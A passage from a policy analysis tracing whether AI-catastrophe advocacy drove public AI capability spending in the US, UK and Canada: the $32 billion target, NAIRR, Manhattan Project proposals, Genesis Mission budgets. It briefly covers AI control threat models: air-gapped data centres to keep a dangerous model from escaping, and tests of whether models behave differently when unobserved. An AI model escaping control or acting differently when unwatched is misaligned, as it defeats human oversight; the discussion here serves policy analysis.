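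Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, also attended. Seven months earlier, he had led the open letter asking companies to pause the training of the most powerful models. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) asked for licensing, security standards, a federal regulator and legal liability for developers. The only research he asked Congress to fund was on AI safety, ways to measure risks, and countermeasures. He may also have endorsed the larger sum aloud, or the senators' staff may have taken his silence for agreement. Either way, the number was already public, because Bajraktari's commission had published it two years earlier.

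The December meeting on AI risks included Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Participants disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, but mostly agreed that managing the risks required more research and collaboration. The senators' summary of the meeting mentions no spending target.

In the roadmap itself, the working group urged Congress to reach $32 billion "as soon as possible", using emergency appropriations to fill the gap. It also made a fairly long list of safety proposals:

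- money for the US AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, and for testing facilities at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
- tools to evaluate whether AI could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- a framework for deciding which models need testing before release;
- an official assessment of how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be.

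The senators did not say how much any of these safety proposals should cost, and they left the legislation to committees. An evaluator comparing the roadmap's safety and capability spending would therefore have a figure only for capabilities. Even that figure includes some safety work, because the senators wanted the research effort to cover topics such as transparency and security.

Schumer argued for the money on grounds of national power. In *Senate AI group punts on regulation*, Lazzaro (2024) quotes him asking for "surge emergency funding to cement America's dominance in AI" and talking of outcompeting China. He told the *New York Times* that regulation was hard because AI was changing too quickly. A group formed partly out of concern about catastrophe ended up with a large spending target for research and no rules, which is roughly what people who worry about warning governments would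 predict.

Technology companies mostly liked the result. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that IBM's chief executive commended the senators and that the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, was glad to find no scaremongering. But Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, objected to the proposals for new export controls and for possibly classifying powerful models, which he thought were responses to overhyped apocalyptic risks.

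Most of the objections to the $32 billion came from people who campaign about AI's present harms. The directors of the AI Now Institute warned that it could entrench the companies that own AI infrastructure. The Electronic Privacy Information Center called the senators' document "a roadmap for the development of AI". Janet Haven, who ran the research institute Data & Society, saw it as a massive public investment in the technology industry's priorities. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) applauded the senators for a step towards reining in the AI arms race and called for regulation, but he did not mention the money. A safety advocate who worried about public spending on AI capabilities could have joined the objectors without giving up much.

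The warnings probably helped put AI on the Senate's agenda, and people who already wanted research money used the opportunity. That would mean the advocates had some influence, even if they did not intend it, but only over a recommendation, since the roadmap had no legal force.

### From a target to a budget

A recommendation is several steps away from a budget. Congress can first pass an authorisation, which sets up a programme and often includes a suggested funding level. It then has to appropriate the money in a separate law, usually every year. The agency may then have some discretion over how much of its appropriation goes to the programme.

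Federal spending on civil AI research fell far short of the target. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that favours more government spending, puts the non-defence total at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025 in *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. That was about a fifth of the $16 billion that the commission wanted for that year. Spending had grown by about 27 per cent a year since fiscal 2020 instead of doubling annually. Some of that growth may also reflect relabelling, since agencies have good reason to describe more of their research as AI when AI is popular.

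Suppose an evaluator thinks the commission caused a tenth of the growth and gives Matheny a fifteenth of the credit. Both fractions are invented, and the second is probably too high, because somebody else would have filled his seat. Spending in fiscal 2025 was about $2.3 billion above its 2020 level, so Matheny's share would be $2.3 billion × 1/10 × 1/15, or about $15 million a year. Mistakenly applying the same fractions to the $32 billion target would raise the supposed harm to over $200 million, mostly by counting money that Congress never spent.

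The gap remained in fiscal 2026, the year spending should have reached $32 billion. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for all fields of science combined. The White House had asked for $3.9 billion. According to the AAU (2026), an association of research universities, NSF spends about $700 million a year on AI researchers and infrastructure.

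Some AI programmes grew quickly in 2026. Skinner, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, reports that the Energy Department awarded a total of up to $5 billion to 278 projects under the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. NSF announced $400 million over four years for laboratories that AI can operate. Even if the Energy Department spent the whole $5 billion in one year, the CSIS total would rise to only about $8 billion.

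New AI funding can also come from existing science budgets. Scientific American (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, promised $5 billion for AI in science while telling a House committee that total research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. For an evaluator, this is still capability spending, but its effects may include the loss of the research it replaced. Kratsios's stated aim was to have the world's best system of AI for science, which reflects hope about AI's usefulness and does not depend on fear of it.

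### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a smaller case than the 32-billion-dollar target, and its history is easier to follow. It gives researchers and students access to computing, data and AI models that they could not otherwise afford. The idea came largely from universities. Russell Wald writes in *We Must Pass CREATE AI Act* that he and his colleagues at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI gathered support from leaders of 22 of the top 30 computer science universities for a federal task force to plan the resource.

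Congress ordered a plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in a January 2021 law, two months before the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended such a resource in its final report. In January 2023, the task force that wrote the plan estimated that a full NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years, mostly for computing and other resources for researchers.

Concern about AI's risks had some effect on how the programme began. In his October 2023 executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, President Joe Biden told NSF to start a pilot. NSF opened it in January 2024 with help from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first call for proposals was for research on making AI safe, secure and trustworthy, and later calls covered many other subjects. The universities' plan was about three years old when Biden signed the order, so fear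 of AI can't explain why the programme existed. It may explain why the first call was for safety research, and perhaps why the pilot started when it did.

The CREATE AI Act would make the NAIRR permanent in law. Members of both parties introduced it in July 2023, and it passed committees in both chambers but lapsed at the end of that Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in March 2025, and senators did the same in April 2026. In June 2026 the House science committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none. LegiScan's record, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), showed no vote by the full House as of early September. The bill will lapse again if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends around the turn of the year.

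Passing the CREATE AI Act would not necessarily provide any money. According to a fact sheet from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, the NAIRR would depend on normal yearly appropriations, within sums Congress had already authorised for AI at NSF. The 2025 House version went further in avoiding new costs by relying on donations from agencies and industry, according to MeriTalk's *House Members Take Another Swing at CREATE AI Act* (2025). The Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) points out that without new appropriations NSF would have to run the NAIRR out of its existing budget.

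Heinrich put $30 million for the NAIRR into a spending bill for fiscal 2025, as his office says in *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*. Congress never enacted that bill and instead passed a stopgap law for the whole year.

NSF has carried on without the act. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026) describes how NSF is turning it into a permanent programme. By September the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. That month the agency gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre (Bruch, 2026). The award pays for coordination and services, so it isn't directly comparable with the task force's $2.6 billion, which was mostly for resources.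 Nobody has yet provided close to $2.6 billion, so an evaluator who attributed that amount to the NAIRR's supporters would repeat the mistake of counting the $32 billion.

### Safety research on shared computers

The NAIRR is mostly a capability budget by the definition used here, because its main effect is to let more people build and use AI. The work it supports is often unrelated to the concerns of safety advocates. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes, for example, a model that recognises crop pests, which researchers trained on a collection of more than 134 million images. But safety researchers need the same machines, because they have to run a model many times, and often retrain it, to find out how it represents a lie or whether it behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

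The subject of a project also does not determine how its results can be used. Researchers developed methods for training language models on human ratings partly to make AI do what people want, but this training also made chatbots much more useful and helped to sell them. Regulators can use a test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack as a warning, but developers can also use it to find out which skills the model still lacks.

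Lawmakers can reserve computing time for safety. PolicyRisk's *CREATE AI Act of 2025*, a summary of the House bill as introduced, describes a rule that would give safety and security projects a significant share of the NAIRR's computing time, and priority when demand exceeds supply. This would probably help researchers who have no other computers. It would do less if a professor already had enough computing for both a safety project and a capability project. The professor could move the safety project to the NAIRR and use the freed machines for the capability project, so the extra computing would go to capabilities even though all the NAIRR time went to safety.

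### What safety groups endorsed

Some safety organisations have openly supported the CREATE AI Act. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress to prepare for AGI, endorsed the Senate bill on safety grounds in a statement released by the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026). He said the NAIRR would support testing and give more resources to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He thought people would lose control of very capable AI without that research.

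Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups in Landau-Taylor's forecast, made a different case. Its president, Brad Carson, said that the bill "accelerates innovation, strengthens our workforce, and democratizes the development" of AI. The group also signed a coalition letter, published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), that used competition with China as an argument for the bill. These arguments may win allies, but they give legislators no particular reason to spend the money on safety.

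The movement that warned senators about extinction has also helped two of the four senators who wrote the roadmap, Rounds and Heinrich, make the case for AI spending beyond the NAIRR. *Joining the ASAP Coalition*, from the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, announced that the fund had joined the two senators' initiative to make American science ten times faster by 2030. The fund promised to support "bold, responsible investments in AI, compute, and scientific infrastructure".

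These endorsements are better evidence against the advocates than anything in the history of the $32 billion target, because the groups deliberately supported spending on capabilities. But if every safety group had stayed silent, the bill would probably have much the same support, though perhaps a weaker claim to be about safety. Universities and technology companies had wanted the NAIRR for years, and the House bill already had 67 cosponsors in 2024. Obernolte himself argued that, without the NAIRR, only large companies would be able to do advanced research.

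The groups have asked for safety budgets as well. In April 2024, three weeks before the senators published their roadmap, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety were among more than 80 companies, universities and other groups that signed a letter asking Congress to fund NIST's AI work in full (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). The results so far are small. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. At the meeting where the committee approved the NAIRR bill, Obernolte proposed authorising $100 million a year for the centre, then withdrew the amendment. The bill that the committee passed would authorise $20 million.

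## Proposals for a government AGI project, and the Genesis Mission

Most of the people behind the $32 billion target and the NAIRR wanted more AI research for reasons other than fear of losing control of AI. A government project to build AGI is a harder case for safety advocates, because one of its early American proponents wanted it for safety reasons. It would also cost far more than shared computers for universities, so this is where warnings about AI should be most likely to lead to large budgets.

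### Hammond's laboratory for dangerous models

In May 2023 Samuel Hammond, an economist at a technology policy group, called in Politico for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety. He gave the details a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He cited forecasts that AGI would arrive within a few years, thought uncontrolled AGI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and doubted that ordinary government procedures would be fast enough.

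Hammond wanted officials from the Energy Department or a similar agency to oversee a joint venture that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have to join. Companies could keep selling and extending their existing models. Anyone training a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, would have to tell the officials, accept outside audits and keep the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) private. The largest training runs could take place only in government data centres with no connection to outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape. Outside researchers would get access to large models to study how they work.

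Much of this is regulation, but Hammond also wanted the government to "pour resources into building models far more powerful" than companies could then afford, including models that people had reason to think were dangerous. He noted that training GPT-4 had cost at most about $200 million, while the original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money. He thought that with several billion dollars, the government could learn what future models would be capable of years before the market produced them.

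His main reason for the project was safety, which he wanted to pursue by building more powerful AI, so its budget would fund both safety and capabilities. The plan also looks similar to Landau-Taylor's forecast that people worried about AI would end up developing it in government laboratories, except that Landau-Taylor expected them to do so through miscalculation.

Hammond knew that such a project might jump straight to a superintelligence. He replied that if AI is as hard to control as Yudkowsky's followers believe, then either everyone is dead anyway or the project will produce solid evidence for shutting AI down. This argument leaves out timing. He wanted the project because it would reach powerful models years before companies did, so if one escaped, the disaster would also come years early. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much safer an isolated government data centre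 would be, which he did not estimate.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on the OpenAI team trying to find ways to control superhuman AI. In June 2024, a few months after OpenAI dismissed him, he published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected AI systems to take over AI research soon afterwards and produce superintelligence. He predicted that the US government would start some kind of AGI project once it understood this, probably by 2027 or 2028. He also thought it should, because no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence.

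His main reason was China. He believed that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that American AI companies' security was so poor that Chinese spies could steal their models. Safety was a supporting reason. If America led by a year or two, it could take some months to work out how to control its AI systems, whereas in a close race nobody would dare to pause. This safety argument depends on America having a rival, because without one, the risk of an AI escaping control would be a reason to go slowly.

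Aschenbrenner predicted a government project as well as recommending one, so his essays are a prominent example of the kind of prediction that Leicht thinks can be self-fulfilling. The essays also reached people close to power, including Ivanka Trump, who drew attention to them on X in September 2024, two months before her father won the presidential election.

*Questions Unasked and Unanswered* doubts that the atomic bomb programme, which had to make only a handful of bombs, is a good model for an organisation that builds AGI. The essay considers cost a more promising parallel, since Aschenbrenner expected AI data centres to cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion. But cost alone doesn't show that the government has to pay. Private investors were to pay for Stargate, which Trump presented half a year after Aschenbrenner wrote.

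### The review commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on what trade with China means for national security. In November 2024, its twelve members unanimously approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report's first recommendation was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race other countries to AGI.

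The commissioners wanted the government to have the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for an order. They did not say how much any of this should cost.

The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that contains the recommendation, argues that leadership in AI could reshape the global balance of power and discusses AI's military uses. Safety was not among the commissioners' reasons. They recommended a race even though the chapter says that America was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models.

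Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, gave a more urgent reason in a Reuters story by Martina and Tong (2024): "China is racing towards AGI." The commission's report of nearly 800 pages mentions AGI only in its recommendations and offers no evidence that China had a programme to build it.

When Axios (2025) asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Commissioner Michael Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" that people would have to discuss. This is close to the reaction that worries Landau-Taylor. Kuiken accepted that AGI would be extremely powerful, treated the danger as a problem for later, and concluded that America should build it first.

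### Where the commission got the idea

It would matter a good deal if the commissioners had learned about AGI's power from people warning about it. The best evidence would be a documented link, such as a citation, a witness or a commissioner's own account of where the idea came from. Without one, the commissioners may have made a similar argument independently, or the only evidence may be that one text came out before another.

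The chapter's discussion of chips, cloud computing and Chinese models has no documented link to Hammond or Aschenbrenner and names neither of them. The commission held its hearing on emerging technologies on 1 February 2024, four months before *Situational Awareness* came out, so no witness there could have drawn on it. Kuiken didn't mention either man when he explained the recommendation to Axios.

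The commission did hear from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the think tank that Matheny founded with Open Philanthropy's money. CSET's testimony at the hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, covered Chinese investment in AI and how China governs the technology. The commission's chapter also cites CSET researchers' finding that most of the Chinese government's investment funds "fail to live up to their ambitions". A footnote cites an argument by Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, and two co-authors that a Chinese model with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 was not necessarily better.

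So people with ties to the safety movement did reach the commission, but these two contributions suggested that China was weaker than it looked, which makes them poor examples of a warning that backfired.

Kuiken's own account fits an independent argument. He told Axios that he was the one who "put this idea on the table" and that he urged his colleagues to assume China might surprise them at any time. At the report's release, according to The Washington Times (2024), he said that if China got there first, America would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". This argument doesn't depend on AI being dangerous in itself, but it does depend on AGI being possible and decisive. Kuiken's explanation for that was that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", which sounds more like a description of the AI companies than of their critics.

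The shared reference to the Manhattan Project is weak evidence of borrowing, since Hammond called "a Manhattan Project for X" a cliché of American politics. He announced the recommendation on the social network X when the report came out, but this shows only that he was following the commission's work.

Still, Aschenbrenner quite possibly had some influence on the commission. It closed its report on 11 October 2024, four months after he published, and its argument about moving first resembles his. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, which suggests that its writers did not know the field well and might have taken the idea of AGI from somebody else. The first recommendation has so little analysis behind it that it may also have been added late.

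Suppose an evaluator guesses that there is a 30 per cent chance the essays gave Kuiken the idea, and a 50 per cent chance that the commission would have recommended something similar without them. The essays' share of the responsibility for the recommendation would then be 0.3 × (1 − 0.5), or 15 per cent. But the recommendation did not include a cost, and Congress has not funded the programme, so there is not yet a capability budget to apply that share to. Most of the 15 per cent would be due to Aschenbrenner's argument about China, since the recommendation does not reflect his concern about control.

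*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites both *Situational Awareness* and the commission's report. It warns that a national project using today's supply chains could end up with Chinese sabotage built into its data centres. The citations show that both texts influenced the later debate, but not that one led to the other.

### Safety advocates against the race

Some safety advocates publicly opposed the plan. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, the March 2025 paper that Leicht was responding to. It argued that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would undermine the security it was meant to provide. The project would need enormous data centres that a rival could easily find. If China's leaders believed that American superintelligence would leave them defenceless, or might escape and kill everyone, they would have good reason to sabotage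 the project before it succeeded. The paper predicted that the threat of sabotage would deter any country from rushing to build superintelligence, and recommended that governments make the threat clear and stable.

They did not oppose all public spending on AI. To keep America competitive, they recommended making more AI chips domestically and bringing AI into the armed forces. A government that followed all their advice would avoid a crash programme for AGI but might still spend heavily on AI capabilities.

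Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman went further in *The Manhattan Trap*, written soon after the commission reported. They accepted the assumptions behind the race, that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, but argued that these assumptions make racing self-defeating. A rival that expects to lose everything may start a war to prevent it. Both sides will take less care to keep their AI systems under control. And if one side wins safely, whoever commands the superintelligence may have enough power to end democracy at home.

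They concluded that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it is confident that the other is doing the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above one half, so inspections and good intelligence could make restraint rational.

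The conclusion holds only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. An official who thinks America could win and keep control of its AI might value racing alone at 5. Racing would then be the better choice at every value of p, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore depends on officials believing the warning about loss of control. If the rest of the argument is right, a safety advocate who convinces a government of that danger weakens the case for an AGI project.

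The risk is that officials will accept only the claim in both papers that superintelligence could be militarily decisive, which is the belief that made the race attractive to Kuiken. Hendrycks and his co-authors try to address this by arguing that a rival would not allow anyone to win. That argument might persuade even an official who doesn't worry about losing control of AI, provided the threat of sabotage is credible.

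### What the Genesis Mission is for

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a Manhattan Project for AI that the government has started. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The order compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. Its stated aims were to speed up scientific discovery, strengthen national security, secure America's lead in energy and get more out of public research money. It also described a global race for technological dominance, but none of these reasons involves a fear of losing control of AI.

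The department is to combine federal scientific data, its supercomputers and AI models in one platform, where AI can help design and run experiments. According to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026), the planned work includes finding the causes of chronic disease, modelling the power grid, detecting biological threats and speeding up weapons design.

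The review commission wanted the government to pay a few leading companies to build AGI, a system that could outperform people at everything. The Genesis Mission instead mostly applies AI to particular scientific problems, and it spreads the work among national laboratories, universities and companies. The leading AI companies supply the mission with existing models and computing.

Genesis still counts as spending on AI capabilities, because it pays for new scientific models and makes AI more widely used. Laboratories and AI agents that automate research might also help with AI research itself, though how much any national effort would speed up frontier AI development is a separate question.

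Hammond had suggested the Energy Department as the home for his project two and a half years earlier, but the department was an obvious choice for any big public computing effort because it already ran the national laboratories and many of the country's largest supercomputers. His essay is linked to Genesis only in that it came first. The same is true of the review commission's recommendation, which came out a year before the order and asked for a different kind of programme. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also promised to support investment in AI and computing for science, and its aims are closer to those of Genesis, but it made that promise to two senators for their own initiative.

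### The money behind the mission

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to Genesis. That figure is easy to misread, because several other sums are in circulation:

| Amount | What it is | Period |
|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | Commitments by about 15 federal agencies | Not stated |
| $2.5 billion | Companies' contributions, mostly computing and access to AI models | Varies |
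| $1.2 billion | White House request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, which both chambers of Congress rejected | Fiscal 2027 |
| $467.8 million | Ceiling in the Senate committee's draft for Genesis work in three Energy Department offices | Fiscal 2027 |
| $293 million | Energy Department's call for research teams | Not stated |

These figures come mainly from *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Adding them up would be a mistake, because the agencies' commitments may include the money for research teams, and one figure is a request that Congress rejected.

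The first research teams also seem likely to get much less than $5 billion. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) makes fairly clear that the Energy Department chose its 278 projects in July through the $293 million call, which works out at about $1 million per project. Skinner gave $5 billion as the total for those projects, which would be about $18 million each, and *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) links the projects to that sum similarly.

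Probably very little of the $5 billion is new money. Agencies can only commit what Congress gives them, and Congress has passed no fiscal 2027 budget for Genesis. Kratsios promised a House committee $5 billion, apparently the same sum, which was to come out of existing science budgets. Agencies may also have relabelled AI work they were already doing, which would add nothing to capability spending.

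The spending period matters just as much. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs Genesis, calls it "a decade-long endeavor". If the agencies spread $5 billion evenly over ten years, they would spend $500 million a year, roughly what the Senate committee proposed for the Energy Department alone in fiscal 2027. If they spent it all in one year, the annual figure would be ten times as high, so an evaluator who has to guess the period could be wrong by that factor even before considering the role of safety advocates.

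The companies' $2.5 billion is not public money, so it doesn't belong in a capability budget. Nvidia promised $1 billion, rival chip company AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. Most of this is AI tools and computing credits, which presumably cost the companies less than the value they assign them. Microsoft pledged $40 million in credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support, according to Burt.

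Public money also goes to companies. Large teams had to include a private partner to apply for the Energy Department's funding, and more companies than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits took part in the winning projects.

### Congress and the fiscal 2027 budget

Genesis had most of the advantages that the second premise seems to require. It had presidential backing, a comparison with the Manhattan Project, a rival in China and the support of the largest AI companies. Yet both chambers turned down the $1.2 billion request. The draft bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released on 12 November set a ceiling of $467.8 million, about 39 per cent of the request, though the two figures cover different offices and are not strictly comparable. Gil told Wilkinson that Genesis was "limited by funding" and that he had been making his case to Congress for many months.

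This is only one budget, and the appropriators may have objected to the new office, the total or cuts elsewhere rather than to AI. But it shows that a government can describe AI as a matter of national power without its legislature agreeing to pay for it. A president persuaded by a warning about AI can redirect existing money, as has happened with Genesis, but can't create a programme on the scale the review commission had in mind unless the appropriations committees are persuaded too.

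A stopgap law continues the Energy Department's fiscal 2026 funding, which comes from a law that Trump signed on 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The stopgap expires on 11 December 2026. Tom Cole, the committee's chair, has proposed extending it to 19 March 2027 in a draft dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026). The draft includes full-year budgets for Congress, military construction and veterans' programmes, but not for the Energy Department. If it passes, Congress will probably not set Genesis's funding until the spring, although the fiscal year began in October.

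## Britain, Canada and the European Union: safety and computing funded together

The British and Canadian governments announced money for AI safety and money for AI computing at the same time. Safety advocacy may have increased the spending on capabilities, but a government may also announce a supercomputer it has planned for years at a safety summit simply because the press will be there. The order of events, the reasons officials gave and what later happened to each budget help to distinguish these explanations.

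### Britain's plans before the summit

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, but its plans for public computing were much older. *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a history of the subject by the technology trade body techUK, gives 2018 as the date of the first official commitment to an exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second.

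In 2022 the government asked Zoubin Ghahramani, an AI researcher at Cambridge, to lead an independent Future of Compute Review. He published it on 6 March 2023 with ten recommendations. According to HPC-UK's *UK Exascale Project Summary* (2023), only two concerned immediate investment: the exascale computer and an AI Research Resource, a set of powerful computers for AI researchers.

The budget nine days later promised around £900 million, which the Treasury meant to pay for both the exascale computer and the AI Research Resource. The University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government* assigns the whole sum to the exascale computer. The AI Research Resource's part was £100 million, according to *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* by UKRI, Britain's public research funder, so adding this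 to the £900 million counts it twice.

Safety had very little to do with these plans. In a joint response to the review, GovAI (2023) complained that the review covered the risks of AI in one short paragraph and made no practical recommendations about them. GovAI and its co-signatories wanted the government to oversee the computers that companies use to develop frontier AI, which is very different from asking it to buy more computers.

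Some people who worried about AI asked for more computers. *Future of compute review*, a submission of evidence held by the University of Cambridge, warned that AI trained on large computers could have severe and unexpected effects. Its first recommendation was more computing for universities, especially for work on beneficial uses of AI, safety and security. It argued that whoever has the computers decides what kind of AI gets built. The submission may have helped the case for the AI Research Resource a little, but most universities would have wanted it anyway.

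### What the summit added

On the first day of the summit, the UK government tripled the AI Research Resource's funding to £300 million to pay for two new supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. It said researchers would use them to test the safety of advanced models and to make breakthroughs in drug discovery and clean energy, and that the increase would "further boost UK AI capabilities". In a post on X reported by Rappler, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, emphasised safety, saying that frontier models were becoming exponentially more powerful and that British scientists needed the tools to make them safe.

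Of Britain's spending on AI capabilities, the extra £200 million is the most likely to have been caused by safety advocacy. Sunak was hosting the world's first summit on AI safety and needed something to announce, and safety was the first reason he gave for the increase. But the resource was already planned, and its supporters had eight months after the budget to ask for more money. Sunak may have brought forward or relabelled an increase that was coming anyway.

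Three weeks later, the government's autumn statement promised another £500 million for AI computing over two years. The summit may have influenced this decision too, although the finance minister was also looking for economic growth.

Concern about safety also moved money in the opposite direction. In April 2023 the government had given an initial £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce, partly so that Britain would have its own capabilities in large AI models. Under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned publicly about the race to build AGI, the taskforce turned to studying the dangers of these models. It became the AI Safety Institute at the summit. At least some of the money intended for capabilities therefore went to safety, and an evaluator who counts the £200 million against advocates should also credit them with this shift.

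The institute also uses the supercomputers. The UK government promised the institute's researchers access to the enlarged AI Research Resource in its launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The £300 million therefore includes some safety spending, though nobody said at the time what share of the computing time the institute would get.

### Computing cuts and the 2025 recovery

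The new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of these plans in August 2024. It dropped £800 million for the exascale computer planned for Edinburgh and the £500 million from the autumn statement. Ministers said the previous government had promised the money without setting any aside. They kept the £300 million for the AI Research Resource, and the AI Safety Institute carried on.

The later cuts greatly change any estimate of the summit's effects. In December 2023, an evaluator might have blamed the summit for £700 million of capability spending, counting the £200 million increase and the £500 million that followed. After the cuts, only £200 million was left. The cuts also show that a government can keep a safety institute while dropping most of its plans for public computing, so supporting a safety institute does not commit anyone to supporting public computing.

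The government soon returned to its computing plans, justifying them mostly on economic grounds and relying little on safety arguments. In January 2025 it accepted the recommendations of the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which included a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource by 2030. In June it revived the Edinburgh supercomputer with up to £750 million. The *UK Compute Roadmap* described computing power as critical to science, industrial competitiveness and "sovereign capability", meaning a country's ability to do something without relying on others. Ministers wanted Britain to shape the future of AI and "not just consume it".

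Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote the action plan, had earlier been Sunak's representative for the summit and helped to set up the taskforce. His work on safety may have given him the standing to write a plan for growth. But he had also spent more than a decade helping to start technology companies, and a Labour government that had made growth its main aim could easily have found someone else to recommend more spending on computing.

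The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when its budget was about £66 million a year. This was large for a body that tests AI but small compared with the computing plans. In 2026 the government went further towards national control of AI with a £1.1 billion plan, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*. By then, officials who wanted public money for AI could argue for it on grounds of growth and independence, without mentioning catastrophe.

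### Canada's C$2.4 billion package

On 7 April 2024 Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced a C$2.4 billion AI package. It included C$2 billion for computing, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2024), and C$50 million for a Canadian AI Safety Institute. Rutka (2024), writing for the research organisation CIFAR in *Federal government announces support for AI priorities*, reports that a further C$350 million was to help businesses and others adopt AI.

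Trudeau's government gave commercial reasons for the package as a whole: to keep Canada's competitive edge, create well-paid jobs and make researchers and companies more productive. It promised to do this responsibly. The safety institute, by contrast, was to study the harm that "advanced or nefarious" systems might do, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site.

Different people also asked for each part. The Logic describes the computing money as a response to calls from executives. One speaker at the announcement called the package a step in the right direction if it gave Canadian companies the resources to compete globally. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who had taken part in the US senators' meeting on AI risks four months earlier, praised the safety institute. The South China Morning Post's *Trudeau unveils US$1.8 billion package for Canada’s AI sector* reports him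 saying that many researchers were very worried about where AI was heading, and that Canada had put itself "on the right side of history".

The requests for computers and for safety that ended up in the same budget did not come from entirely separate lobbies. Bengio, a safety advocate, had also urged Canada to build a public supercomputer costing around C$1 billion. He founded Mila, a research institute in Montreal that would benefit from one, and he wanted governments to be able to work on AI without depending on large companies. Like Jason Matheny on the American commission, he worried about catastrophe and openly wanted more public money for AI research. If his advice influenced the C$2 billion, the government was doing what he asked rather than misunderstanding a warning.

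Canada had funded a national AI strategy since 2017, much of it through Mila and two other institutes, so new fears about AI are not needed to explain why it budgeted for AI in 2024. Executives were also asking for the computing money, and Trudeau used their arguments to defend it. Even if Bengio was very persuasive, an evaluator should credit him with only part of that money.

### From CERN for AI to gigafactories

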